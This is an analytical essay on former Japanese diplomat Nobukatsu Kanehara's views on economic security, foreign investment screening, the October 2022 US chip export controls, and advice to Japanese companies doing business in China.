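# Nobukatsu Kanehara on US–China technology competition, semiconductors and export controls

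## Kanehara's role and the start of Japan's economic security policy, 2018–2020

Nobukatsu Kanehara is a former Japanese diplomat who worked at the centre of Shinzo Abe's government from 2012 to 2019. Since then he has taught and commented on security, including the technology rivalry between the United States and China. He joined the Foreign Ministry in 1981, served at the embassy in Seoul and later ran the ministry's international law bureau. When Abe returned to power in December 2012, Kanehara moved to the prime minister's office as assistant chief cabinet secretary for foreign affairs. In 2014 he also became deputy secretary general of the new National Security Secretariat (NSS), the office that serves Japan's National Security Council. In *安倍長期政権の世界史的遺産*, an interview in the journal *Gaiko* about Abe's legacy, Kanehara (2020) called the creation of that council the government's first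 job in foreign and security policy.

Kanehara retired from government in 2019 but still advises it. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第16回）議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 25 June 2026, list him as a member of the expert council on economic security law and as a director of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

Economic security means using economic policy to protect a state from military threats and from economic pressure by other states. In Japan the policy came before any agreed definition. Shigeru Kitamura, who headed the NSS when it gained an economic division, told The Japan Journal that no clear definition existed. *Japan's Economic Security and the Role of the Private Sector*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines it as the area where national security and economics intersect, and notes that the phrase first entered the government's economic policy guideline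 in July 2020. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party of Japan (2021) wrote of ensuring the country's independence, survival and prosperity "from an economic perspective", and complained that few people in Japan saw the need. Amano (2022), in *Japan's Economic Statecraft*, credits the concept to the government of Yoshihide Suga, which took office in September 2020, but adds that discussion had been building for about five years. Kanehara's involvement began in 2018, which fits better with that earlier start.

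Export controls, one of the main tools of economic security policy, require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go abroad. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs them. The hard cases are dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. CSIS gives the Japanese examples of machine tools, which can make both car parts and centrifuges for enriching uranium, and carbon fibre, which is used in both aircraft and missiles. Japan held 54% of the world carbon fibre market in 2019.

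Decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and technology ties between two economies, can be partial or complete. *アジアの地域統合とグローバルエコノミー* (Hosaka, 2019), a set of slides by the head of METI's trade and economic cooperation bureau, summarised an American think-tank report that placed the options on a scale from free trade to Cold War containment. The report argued for "partial disengagement", with both economies partly closed. Among other things, it proposed that a few like-minded countries coordinate export controls on particular equipment. Hosaka's slide gives the example of chipmaking equipment, of which Japan is a leading supplier.

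### The warning from METI

Kanehara described the history of the NSS economic division in an interview with the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* in 2020, between the division's opening in April and the US presidential election in November. He recalled that about two years earlier, a METI official had warned that the United States was tightening its controls on technology and that Japan had to respond.

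In August 2018 the US adopted two laws, one on exports and one on foreign investment. According to Hosaka's slides, the export law went beyond finished products to cover "emerging" technologies, many of them still in universities and start-ups, and "foundational" technologies that defence production depends on. METI was guessing at the scope of the second group, which the slide describes as "semiconductors, etc.?" The US Commerce Department proposed 14 fields of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, microprocessors and advanced computing, and received 239 comments. Many respondents asked it to define the technologies clearly and coordinate with allies.

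METI had its own reason to take such a warning seriously, which Kanehara traced to the Toshiba Machine case of 1987. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. Each government enforced the lists through its own licences, and METI's predecessor did this in Japan. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for cutting ship propellers, falsely describing them in its licence papers as simpler models that the rules allowed. After the sale became public in 1987, American officials charged that it had helped Soviet submarines run more quietly. How much it helped remained in dispute, but the sale caused a crisis in the alliance. Members of Congress smashed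 a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, the chairman and president of the parent company resigned, and Congress wrote sanctions into its 1988 trade act.

COCOM closed in 1994, and the arrangements Japan relied on by 2018 were slow. According to Hosaka's slides, Japan could not in principle add an item to its control list until one of the international export control regimes had agreed to it. These regimes have about 40 members each, and a change took at least a year and a half to two years. One of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, includes Russia and China. So if the United States acted quickly and alone, Japan could not follow quickly. In response, METI argued in 2019 for agreements among a smaller number of allies and suggested that Japan consider its own controls.

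In April 2019 the ministry also opened an office to study technologies and find "choke points" in supply chains, where production depends on very few suppliers. One of its worked examples was chip manufacturing. METI's *Interim Report (Overview)* (2019), from October, set out a strategy for controlling critical technology. Hosaka's slides, from November, called for stronger machinery across the whole government, modeled on the US National Security Council, which has specialists in emerging technology, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and international economics. By April 2020 the NSS had its economic division. CSIS lists telecommunications, export control, digital currency and pandemic response among the division's subjects. A panel at Brookings (2020) placed the division among several Japanese moves of the period, including tighter investment screening aimed mainly at China.

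METI was plainly pushing in that direction, though none of this proves that the conversation Kanehara remembered started the process. Kanehara is a better witness to the beginning of that process than to its end, because the division opened after Kanehara had left. Kitamura claims responsibility for setting it up. Although METI was alert to the issue, CSIS found that the ministry did not always know the security applications of dual-use technologies, while the Defence Ministry did not always know the latest commercial ones.

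### Screening foreign investors

Kanehara's main example of a gap in the old system was foreign investment. Buying a share in a company can give an investor access to technology that export licensing would have blocked. Kanehara said the Finance Ministry had jurisdiction over such purchases but could not judge the technologies involved. Most other ministries did not check the purchases for security risks. A purchase could therefore go through the proper channels without anyone asking whether the company's product had a military use.

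Japan revised its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act in November 2019, and the new rules took effect in May 2020. Previously, a foreign investor had to notify the government before buying 10% or more of a listed company in a designated sector, such as weapons, nuclear power, telecommunications or certain dual-use goods. The revision cut this threshold to 1%. According to Hosaka's slides, 1% was chosen because it is the holding that lets a shareholder put a proposal to the general meeting under Japanese company law. Among the G7 countries, only the United States, which has no minimum, set a lower threshold. Italy's was 3% and Germany's was 10%.

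The law included a broad exemption, because a 1% rule without exceptions would have caught many ordinary investors while the government was trying to double the stock of foreign direct investment to 35 trillion yen. Investors could skip the advance notice if they took no seat on the board, did not propose selling or closing an important business, and did not seek access to non-public technical information relevant to national security. The exemption did not cover investors with a record of violations, purchases in the most sensitive sectors or, generally, state-owned enterprises. Officials could issue recommendations and orders to anyone who broke the conditions.

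Kanehara doubted that the 1% threshold would work by itself because of the gap in expertise. Officials hear about more purchases under a lower threshold, but it doesn't help them recognise the ones that matter. The exemption arguably makes expertise more important, since someone has to work out whether a seemingly passive shareholder has been asking a company's engineers for confidential information.

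Kanehara drew a comparison with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975. *Economy and Security in the Era of Sino-American Rivalry* (2020), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), describes how Japan once prompted a tightening of the American rules. In the 1980s the Japanese company Fujitsu moved to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, and Congress responded with a provision that let the president block foreign takeovers on security grounds. The provision was part of the same 1988 trade act that punished Toshiba. The investment law of 2018 went further by letting CFIUS review investments that did not give the investor control but did give it a say in decisions or access to inside information at a company dealing in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

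The US Treasury chairs CFIUS, so a finance ministry leads the American system too. The American system differs in that the Defense, State and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies also take part. Japan could have closed much of the gap by bringing other ministries into the review, without changing which ministry had jurisdiction.

Later events supported Kanehara on this point. More than five years after the 1% rule took effect, the government was still trying to add the part he had called missing. By the end of 2025, the Finance Ministry's own expert panel had called for screening across several ministries, in cooperation with the security agencies, according to an editorial in The Japan News. Asia News Network reported in December 2025 that the government planned to submit a bill in 2026, and that a Japanese version of CFIUS would probably bring together the Finance Ministry,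 METI and the NSS.

### The 2020 forecasts and the objections of business

In the *Yomiuri* interview, Kanehara also said that Japan would have to choose if the confrontation between the United States and China sharpened. He expected that Joe Biden, then running against Donald Trump, would not restore the earlier American approach to China if elected, and that Japanese business would find the new rivalry harder to live with than the Cold War.

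The forecast about Biden was perhaps the safest of these, since both American parties had backed the 2018 laws. Kanehara also had a deeper reason, which he gave in Keidanren's *世界の政治経済・安全保障環境を俯瞰する* (2020), the record of a discussion that Japan's main business federation held on 19 November 2019. He argued that Japan accounted for 60% of the US trade deficit in the 1980s and resolved the dispute by letting the yen triple in value and moving production abroad, much of it to America. China, which accounted for about half of the deficit in 2019, could not do the same, because it needed its factories at home to employ the new graduates who entered the labour market every year, and Washington had begun to turn Chinese investment away. On this view, the friction came more from the two countries' positions than from Trump, so a change of president would not end it.

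The comparison with the Cold War came up in the same discussion. Shinya Katanozaka, president of the airline group ANA Holdings, pointed out that the United States and China were the world's two largest economies and that Japan could not cut its economic ties with either. Japanese companies had never depended on the Soviet market in that way. ANA was already affected, as its traffic in chips to China and finished smartphones from there to the United States had dropped sharply.

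Kanehara acknowledged in the *Yomiuri* interview that business had objections to the new policy. The Keidanren discussion shows what company leaders were saying to Kanehara in person a few months earlier:

- Kuniharu Nakamura, chairman of the trading house Sumitomo Corporation, said that nobody could easily take China out of a supply chain and put the rest back together. Companies might spread production across more countries for the sake of security, but Nakamura doubted that this was rational.
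- On Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, Nakamura complained that companies faced something like a loyalty test. Refusing technology that was both advanced and cheap went against economic logic, and firms that refused it could fall behind rivals that did not.
- Nobuyuki Hirano, chairman of the bank Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, warned that investment controls, including Japan's own revision, were restricting the free movement of capital that had driven global growth. Hirano also thought that nobody could contain China as the West had contained the Soviet Union.
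- Katanozaka said that Keidanren broadly supported the revised investment law as long as controls stayed within what was necessary, but worried that it might damage Japan's competitiveness in the long run.

These were serious objections, and Japan's recent actions had provided some evidence for them. In 2019 it tightened export controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used, and Japan accounted for more than half of world sales of those chemicals. Such controls can lead customers to replace their suppliers, and Seoul responded by backing domestic production. CSIS judged that the controls threatened the competitiveness of Japan's own chemical companies. The private sector also paid for 78% of Japan's research and development in 2017, so the government had little leverage over technology and would find it hard to carry out a policy that companies resented.

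Kanehara did not really answer the objections about cost, replying that markets and power politics follow different logics and that globalisation cannot prevent a struggle when great powers rise and decline. Kanehara did accept that restrictions alone would not win the competition. The United States was falling behind in fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and meant to retake the lead in whatever came next. Kanehara told the executives that Japan had no time to cry over 5G either and should push ahead with projects such as the optical network planned by the telecommunications company NTT.

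By the autumn of 2020, Kanehara had told *Gaiko* that Washington was decoupling from China in semiconductors and telecommunications, but that this could not be fully effective unless the whole West took part. This strengthens the forecast about having to choose, because if the controls needed allies in order to work, the United States would sooner or later ask Japan to join them, as it did over chipmaking equipment before Japan adopted its own controls in 2023.

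## October 2022: why Kanehara ties chips and computing to military power

On 13 October 2022 Kanehara explained to a business audience why a government would want to control technology. He gave the keynote, *日本の国防と経済安全保障* (2022), on national defence and economic security, at a symposium of the NLI Research Institute, the think tank of the insurer Nippon Life. In the panel discussion that followed, he said businesspeople could not understand the "security" in economic security without knowing what soldiers think about. He said soldiers think about technology because it decides wars.

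### Three wars as evidence

Kanehara acknowledged that population, troop numbers and warship numbers matter, and that morale matters a great deal, as Ukraine was then showing against Russia. But he said that suicide pilots cannot, in the end, beat nuclear weapons. He cited three wars as turning points.

In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States took satellites built to watch Soviet missiles and used them on an ordinary battlefield. As Kanehara described it, the satellites detected the flash when Iraqi forces fired, and American units guided by GPS struck them in the dark. He put American losses at about 100, and said Russia and China then worked hard to catch up. Satellites and GPS did matter, especially for crossing a desert without landmarks. But destroying a target after detecting its flash was harder than he made it sound. American satellites detected Iraq's Scud missile launches,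 yet the US Air Force's own post-war survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the new weapons produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis were so much less skilled than their opponents.

Crimea in 2014 is the weakest of the three. In the keynote, Kanehara compares the Russian cyberattack to a general anaesthetic, saying that power and communications went down at once and special forces walked in. But Russian forces cut many of Crimea's links physically, by seizing telecom sites and damaging cables. The cyberattack that blacked out part of Ukraine came in December 2015, in another region. Russia also already had thousands of troops at its Crimean naval base, and the government in Kyiv had just fallen.

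The third case is Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces in the autumn of 2020 (Kanehara's slides misdate the war to 2022). He said Turkish attack drones costing about 20 million yen each wiped out tanks supplied by Russia. The drones did destroy many tanks and air defences, but they cost several million dollars each, many times Kanehara's figure. Azerbaijan also captured many of the tanks rather than destroying them, and its infantry took the key town of Shusha largely on foot.

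The cases support the claim that a new technology gives a large advantage while the other side has no answer to it, which is narrower than "technology decides". Kanehara's own account of Ukraine in 2022 fits this claim better than it fits his slogan. In that account, American cyber defence blunted the Russian attacks, and the result was a muddy ground war that he likened to the First World War. If the advantage depends on the gap between the two sides, a government has reason both to widen its own lead and to slow its rival, as Kanehara goes on to argue.

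### What the computing is for

Kanehara's fullest example of military computing is cyber defence. A state places sensors in the networks of its government, banks and critical infrastructure and copies the traffic into a supercomputer. He estimates that the supercomputer could hold four or five years of Japan's data. It searches the logs for malicious programs, using a database and artificial intelligence. Some of these programs lie dormant until a war starts and then cut the power. Specialists trace each program to its sender, and a military unit can then break into the sender's computer.

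Kanehara gave Japan the top mark, 5, for repelling cyberattacks at the level of those during the Tokyo Olympics, and a 1 for holding its own against the Russian or Chinese military. The Self-Defense Forces' cyber unit had grown from 90 people to 500, but he thought about 10,000 was normal. The law also barred the unit from entering other people's computers in peacetime. Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 that lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and disable the servers behind serious attacks.

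Computing power also turns stolen records into intelligence. Kanehara described how a foreign intelligence service could load millions of medical and personal records into a supercomputer and, within a minute, have a profile of a troublesome official, including illnesses and eating habits. The service could then use the profile for blackmail.

Kanehara mentioned AI only once more in the keynote, as a way to trace suppliers' ties to China from public information. Quantum technology appears in a list of fields that the Pentagon funds, alongside advanced computing and hypersonic flight, and the slides propose a quantum and cyber research centre at Yokosuka, funded at a trillion yen a year. He did not discuss AI weapons or the chips used to train AI models, so the talk is not evidence of his views on either in 2022.

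Another panellist, Kazuto Suzuki, gave the most direct evidence that chips matter to an army. Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who had served on the United Nations panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, argued that export controls were hurting Russia more than financial sanctions were, because it could not get the semiconductors and other parts it needed to make weapons. Russia did depend on imported chips, but it later got around the controls by buying them through third countries, and rebuilt much of its missile production.

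### American fears and the two aims

Kanehara said the United States spent 80 trillion yen a year on defence and 10 trillion on defence research and development. He said this research money had let the country lead the world in science, but that China and the large technology companies were now catching up, and Americans were seriously considering for the first time that they might lose.

Kanehara's claim about companies is well supported. Alphabet, Apple, Amazon and Meta together reported spending more than $130 billion on research and development in 2021, above the Pentagon's own research budget. This isn't obviously a loss for the United States, though, since all four are American. Kanehara said the Pentagon draws on what such companies develop, and he praised Google and Apple for their cybersecurity work.

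Kanehara therefore defined economic security, from a security standpoint, as having only two aims, which are to strengthen the Self-Defense Forces and the US military and to avoid strengthening the Chinese military. For him, the policy question was how to intervene in markets to achieve these aims. He expected globalisation to continue, with security measures patched on where needed.

This is much narrower than the usual Japanese definitions, including the ruling party's. The party's December 2020 proposal, which Shiraishi (2022) takes as the start of the recent debate, was based on "strategic autonomy" and "strategic indispensability". The four parts of Japan's economic security law of May 2022 cover supply chains for critical goods, the security of core infrastructure, support for advanced technology, and secret patents. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute's study group report, *2022年度経済安全保障研究会報告書*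 (2023), the law extends the idea of security from military force to economic matters such as supply chains.

Suzuki's account on the panel was wider too. He divided economic security into three tasks that pull in different directions:

- **Supply chains.** A country reduces its dependence on others so that they cannot hurt it by cutting off goods, as China did with rare earths in 2010. Stockpiles and substitutes can be enough. When masks ran short in the pandemic, cloth ones helped fill the gap.
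- **Control of technology.** Keeping a technology at home stops it from strengthening a foreign military. It also keeps other countries dependent on Japan, which gives Japan something to retaliate with.
- **Other states' rules.** Companies need protection from harm done by foreign regulation. An American law on forced labour in Xinjiang can hit a Japanese firm, and if the firm complies with American sanctions, China's law against foreign sanctions can hit it as well.

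Only the control of technology matches Kanehara's second aim fairly closely. The last task falls outside his scheme because the harm may come from Japan's own ally. Kanehara plainly knew about these problems, since his keynote covers the pandemic, earthquakes and rare earths, and he warned the panel's audience that American rules could affect Japanese firms. The two aims work best for identifying dangerous technologies and are a poor guide to whether Japan should stockpile medicines.

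A retired Japanese air force general made a similar argument that year in the Institute of Geoeconomics article *Japan's policy on China is critically lacking a military perspective*, putting military superiority at the centre of economic security. The article notes that Russia's Orlan-10 surveillance drone carried a commercially available Japanese camera and a small engine developed in Japan, which shows why the test is hard to apply.

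### Kanehara's reading of China

Military–civil fusion is China's national strategy of joining civilian and military research and industry so that each can use the other's technology. JIIA (2022) dates the phrase to 2006. Tai Ming Cheung (2022), a specialist on China's defence economy at the University of California, San Diego, writes in *Inside China's Techno-Security State* that Xi Jinping made military–civil fusion a national priority in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017. The leadership approved a formal strategy in March 2018 but never published it.

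Kanehara's slides list fusion as one of the ways China was closing the technological gap. Cheung is more cautious about its progress. He calls fusion a daunting task because China's civilian and defence industries had long been separate, and warns that crackdowns on technology companies and the long pandemic lockdowns could disrupt the larger effort. JIIA reports that mentions of fusion in the Chinese military's newspaper fell sharply from 2019, and points to trade friction and growing foreign concern. The drop looks more like discretion than a change of policy, but it makes progress harder to judge from outside.

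Kanehara thought China does this to keep the Communist Party in power. China's development began under Deng Xiaoping, after Mao's death. Deng kept the country open to foreign capital even after the killings at Tiananmen in 1989, but ruled out democracy. On this account, the Party sees the economy only as a tool. Kanehara saw the same motive in China's pipelines through Central Asia and its ports in Myanmar and Pakistan, which reduce its reliance on shipping through the Strait of Malacca. Cheung gives him a good deal of support, writing that Xi "was haunted by the collapse of the Soviet Union" and sees the gravest threats as internal. But Kanehara makes it sound as if the Party had followed one plan all along, while Cheung also notes in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications* that development was by far the top national priority from Deng to Hu Jintao,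 and that Xi raised security to the same level or higher.

Kanehara also said that China's information industry grew so fast in order to watch 1.4 billion people, and that China discouraged cash so that the state could record what each person buys. This account of the industry's origins is doubtful, because private companies built China's payment apps, and Alibaba started Alipay in 2004 to help strangers trust each other when shopping online. He also said that Xi reined in Alibaba because the Party would not tolerate a rival financial power, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry grew to serve the Party's purposes.

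A better version of the claim is that demand for surveillance helped part of the industry grow. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, that the purchases reduced later unrest, and that the companies with the contracts went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers.

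Kanehara conceded that everyone copies foreign technology. Americans took British textile technology, and Toyota's founder dismantled American cars to study the parts. He objected that China does it as a state, using spies, hackers, students, joint ventures, takeovers and salaries of 50 million yen a year for foreign engineers. He knew that several of these methods are legal, and joint ventures worried him precisely because they transfer technology openly. Cheung's account of a "whole-of-nation effort" is consistent with state direction, but he also describes the strategy as "market-supported" and aimed at turning an imitator into an original innovator by the early 2030s.

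One of Kanehara's examples was a Harvard professor arrested for fraud over Chinese money, evidently the chemist Charles Lieber. The example is weaker than it sounded, because prosecutors did not charge Lieber with passing on technology. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences.

### Chips and a war over Taiwan

The keynote's clearest example of the risk from US–China rivalry was the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war over Taiwan would destroy its factories and could halt supply worldwide. That risk is behind the push to make chips at home or in friendly countries, including at TSMC's new plant in Kumamoto. Kanehara told the panel that China was doing the same, because both sides expected chips to run short once a war began. China also expected tighter American controls. But its effort dates back at least to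 a Chinese plan for 2006–2020, which, according to Cheung, included high-end chips and chipmaking equipment among its megaprojects.

Kanehara did not think TSMC's presence would stop China from attacking; he thought China would bomb the factories regardless. In his view, people who start wars expect to finish them quickly and do not think much about business. If you tell them the damage will be 10 or 20 trillion yen, he said, they answer that they will pay. His example was Vladimir Putin, and he thought Xi might come to resemble Putin, because nobody dares to contradict a dictator who has ruled for long enough.

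The opposing view has been known since about 2000 as the "silicon shield". The phrase comes from the journalist Craig Addison, and Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. This view holds that China needs the chips too and could not simply take over their production by force. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. It also holds that the world's need for these chips gives the United States a strong reason to defend the island.

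Kanehara has a fair reply on the economic cost, and the invasion of Ukraine supports him, but his figures were far too low. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, against the roughly $70–140 billion in his example, and "we'll pay" is harder to imagine at that price. He also did not address the military danger of American intervention, which even a leader indifferent to business would have to weigh. His own warning about the loss of TSMC is a reason to expect intervention. If the chip industry does shield Taiwan in this way, new factories in Arizona and Kumamoto make the allies safer in a war but may make war slightly more likely. This is hard to test, because American forces in the region also deter China.

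### Japan's research money

Kanehara turned to the research budget because he wanted to strengthen Japan's forces. In the 2020 *Yomiuri* interview, he had put Japan's publicly funded research at 4 trillion yen a year and argued that it should serve defence as well. In the keynote, he said that about 2 trillion of this went through the science ministry's funding agency and 650 billion through METI's, while the Defence Ministry received 160 billion, which a friend of his said was less than the friend's own company spent. The US government, by comparison, spent 20 trillion yen on research and gave half to the Pentagon.

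He thought this hurt industry as much as defence. New technologies often fail between the laboratory and the market because no investor will take the risk. He argued that other countries use national security to justify public funding at that stage, and allow for failure. His examples were the internet, which did begin as a Pentagon project, and the vaccine maker Moderna, which he traced to Pentagon research after the anthrax attacks in the United States. He overstated the Pentagon's role in Moderna, which private investors founded in 2010, three years before the Pentagon's research agency gave it a grant.

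Kanehara wanted the Defence Ministry to give company laboratories about a trillion yen a year. He claimed that they received no money for security research, although the ministry had run a small grant scheme open to companies since 2015.

Kanehara laid much of the blame on academia, and in his slides he named the Science Council of Japan, the national body representing scientists, as a barrier. It held a permanent seat on the government council that divides the research budget. He complained that programmes began with talk of defence, but that this talk disappeared once the money arrived.

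The council declared in 1950 that scientists would never do research for the purpose of war, because it regretted their part in the Second World War. It repeated this in 1967. In a statement of March 2017, it upheld both declarations and argued that military funding threatens the independence and open publication that research needs, because officials may steer the work and keep the results secret. It objected that the ministry's own staff monitored the progress of projects under the 2015 scheme, and it asked for more civilian funding instead. It told universities to set up their own reviews of whether a project was appropriate, but it did not ban defence research outright.

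In July 2022 the council's president, the physicist Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the government that research could no longer be sorted simply into dual-use and other kinds. Some newspapers took this as a retreat, but on 27 July, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics, the council said it still rejected research for the purpose of war.

By then the two sides largely agreed that civilian technology has military uses, but they still disagreed over who should direct the research and whether anyone could publish it. Kanehara's proposal to send the money to companies avoids part of the problem, since companies keep secrets anyway. It helps less with universities, where the council's worry about secrecy applies more strongly and whose researchers Kanehara also wanted to contribute.

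## October 2022: Kanehara's advice on US export controls and business in China

On 7 October 2022, six days before Kanehara spoke at the symposium, the US Commerce Department issued its widest controls yet on chip exports to China. He did not mention them by name, but his listeners now had to deal with them, and they are a good test of his advice.

### The controls of 7 October

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

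A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two thresholds. The first was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because training a large AI model spreads the work over many chips. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and just met the data threshold. Less powerful chips also needed a licence if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer above a set size.

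For chipmaking equipment, the bureau listed certain deposition machines, which lay thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten on a silicon wafer. It also restricted supplies to advanced factories. Any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, needed a licence if the supplier knew it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the processing, of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
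- NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less.

The bureau would normally refuse these licences, but it promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, including Japan.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign plant if the plant, or a major part of it, is a product of such technology. The bureau added a version for advanced chips and computers going to China and another for Chinese supercomputers. So a Taiwanese factory using American chipmaking machines could need a US licence to send an AI chip to China, even if nothing in the chip was American.

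The bureau also widened the rule for 28 organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The 28 included national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology and AI companies such as SenseTime.

The bureau's introduction suggests that the advanced-computing version also covered some items used in chipmaking, but the regulation lists only chips, computers, their components and related technology. The difference mattered to Japan, whose strength is in chipmaking machines.

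### A Japanese machine and a Chinese customer

Suppose that in late October 2022 a Chinese factory wants to buy a chipmaking machine that a Japanese company has built in Japan and priced at 1 billion yen. The company would need to ask four questions, in this order.

1. Do American rules reach the machine? Under the bureau's 25% rule, they do if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. With 200 million yen of such parts the machine stays outside, and with 300 million it falls inside. American technology used to design the machine does not count towards the share, which is the gap that the direct product rule fills. An older version of that rule, based on national security, can catch the machine if it is itself on the US control list for that reason and derives directly from certain American technology.
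2. Who is the customer? If it is one of the 28 organisations, a much broader range of American technology brings the machine under US rules. The same applies if the company knows that the factory will use the machine to make parts that one of the 28 has ordered, so it has to think about its customer's customers. For most others on the Entity List, the listing matters only if US rules already reach the machine. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been on the list since 2020 but was not among the 28.
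3. What does the factory make? If US rules reach the machine and the factory makes 14-nanometre logic chips, the company needs a licence. If the factory makes only older 28-nanometre chips, it doesn't, unless the machine is on the control list or the customer is on the Entity List. If the company cannot find out, it needs a licence anyway.
4. What happens next? The bureau will probably refuse a licence for an advanced factory in Chinese ownership. If US rules do not reach the machine, the company needs no American licence, but its American employees might. A US citizen may not ship or service even a wholly Japanese machine for an advanced Chinese factory without one.

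Japan's own controls, which it tightened in 2023, apply separately. In December 2024 the United States added a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, with an exemption for Japan. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide from a company that sells export-compliance services, counts 11 versions of the FDPR as of October 2026.

### What Kanehara told companies

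Kanehara's advice in the panel discussion was more relaxed than his account of China might suggest. He said companies could invest there as long as they considered the risk. In his view, only the most advanced technology affected security, and it was natural to make money in China from everything else.

Kanehara's main examples were American. He said Ford employed about 30,000 people in China and had no intention of closing its four factories there. According to him, Ford's people said only a fool would build cars elsewhere and ship them in, because the market was huge and still growing by 3–4% a year. He added that the company used Huawei for its communications but paid for encryption that it thought nobody could break. He concluded that the Pentagon was not worried about sales of ordinary cars but would worry about losing self-driving technology.

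Kanehara said that Boeing sold one in four of its aircraft to China and that members of Congress attacked it as pro-Chinese. By his account, Boeing answered that it did no development in China, unlike Airbus, and delivered finished aircraft as black boxes. He said Boeing also liked to say that it made Taiwan's F-18 fighters. Taiwan has no F-18s, but it does fly the F-16, which Lockheed Martin makes.

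Both examples were out of date by October 2022. Ford's sales in China roughly halved between 2016 and 2021. China took about a quarter of Boeing's aircraft before 2019, but it grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing's best-selling jet, after two crashes and accepted no new ones until 2024. Export controls caused neither problem. A company can protect its sensitive technology and still lose its Chinese business, which is a reason to take the first half of Kanehara's advice, about weighing the risk, more seriously than his examples suggest.

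Ford also builds its cars in China through joint ventures with Chinese companies. In the keynote earlier that day, Kanehara had warned that Japan's foreign exchange law did not protect against technology leaks through joint ventures. A company can follow both pieces of advice only if it can keep its valuable knowledge out of the venture. A carmaker can do this by keeping its self-driving research at home, but it is much harder for a parts maker whose main secret is how it runs its production line.

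Kanehara suggested that companies working with the United States on advanced technology separate their China business from their American business. This would mean two sets of accounts and higher costs, which he told them to regard as insurance. Suzuki, his fellow panellist, agreed and recommended firewalls between the two.

Under the October rules, a legal separation would probably not be enough. The rules apply to the machine, its technology, its destination and the nationality of the people who service it, so a new subsidiary selling the same machine to the same factory has the same problem. The split helps if the China business does without controlled American parts, American technology and American staff. That takes engineering as well as accounting, and may cost far more than Kanehara implied.

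He also wanted companies to plan for a war over Taiwan, which he treated as a different problem from peacetime compliance. He said they should think about insurance and how to recover their investment before a war began. Many Americans, he said, expected an attack before 2030, while he had tended to think of 2032 or 2035 as the dangerous time.

Staff would need to leave early. Once Japan and China were at war, diplomatic relations would end, and Tokyo could pass messages only through a country such as Switzerland. It could not promise to keep its citizens in China safe, though they might get out through third countries. Japanese people in Taiwan might not be able to leave at all.

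### Cautious companies and unclear rules

Kanehara told Japanese companies not to be more sensitive than necessary. He called American companies ferocious because they find out what the government forbids and then go right up to that limit.

Suzuki had the same impression. Japanese executives, he said, talked about "China" or "Xinjiang" as a whole, without checking what the United States restricted or whether a rule was a ban or only a goal. Many gave up business because of the general mood. He advised them to study the rules with American lawyers and then look creatively for what they could still sell.

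Yasuhide Yajima, chief economist at the NLI Research Institute, put more of the responsibility on government. He said American companies cut their planned investment in China in 2018 and 2019, while the US government was still deciding its policy, and increased it sharply in 2021 once the main rules were in place. Officials like to word laws vaguely to give themselves discretion. Yajima thought vague laws were especially harmful in Japan, where companies had spent decades avoiding risk and would do less than the law allowed.

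However, the survey figures Yajima presented show few companies planning to cut back in China. In a July 2022 survey of about 100 company presidents by the newspaper *Nikkei*, 55.7% said the risk of doing business in China was rising, but only 3.2% planned to reduce its share of their business over the next ten years, and about 40% did not know. Companies may still have been turning down new projects out of caution, which this question would not detect, but the panel's evidence for over-caution was mostly the speakers' own conversations with executives. According to JIIA, American companies were split, with large firms in finance, chips, chemicals and medical equipment staying committed to China and smaller ones leaving because of rising costs and unpredictable conditions.

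The October rules give Yajima some of what he wanted, since a company can check a chip against a numerical limit. But they are less predictable in other ways. The equipment controls took effect the day they were released, and the bureau took public comments only afterwards. It also kept the power to require an individual company to get a licence for a particular sale. A company that stays well within the limits may therefore be leaving room for the next change rather than being timid.

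### Where to draw the line

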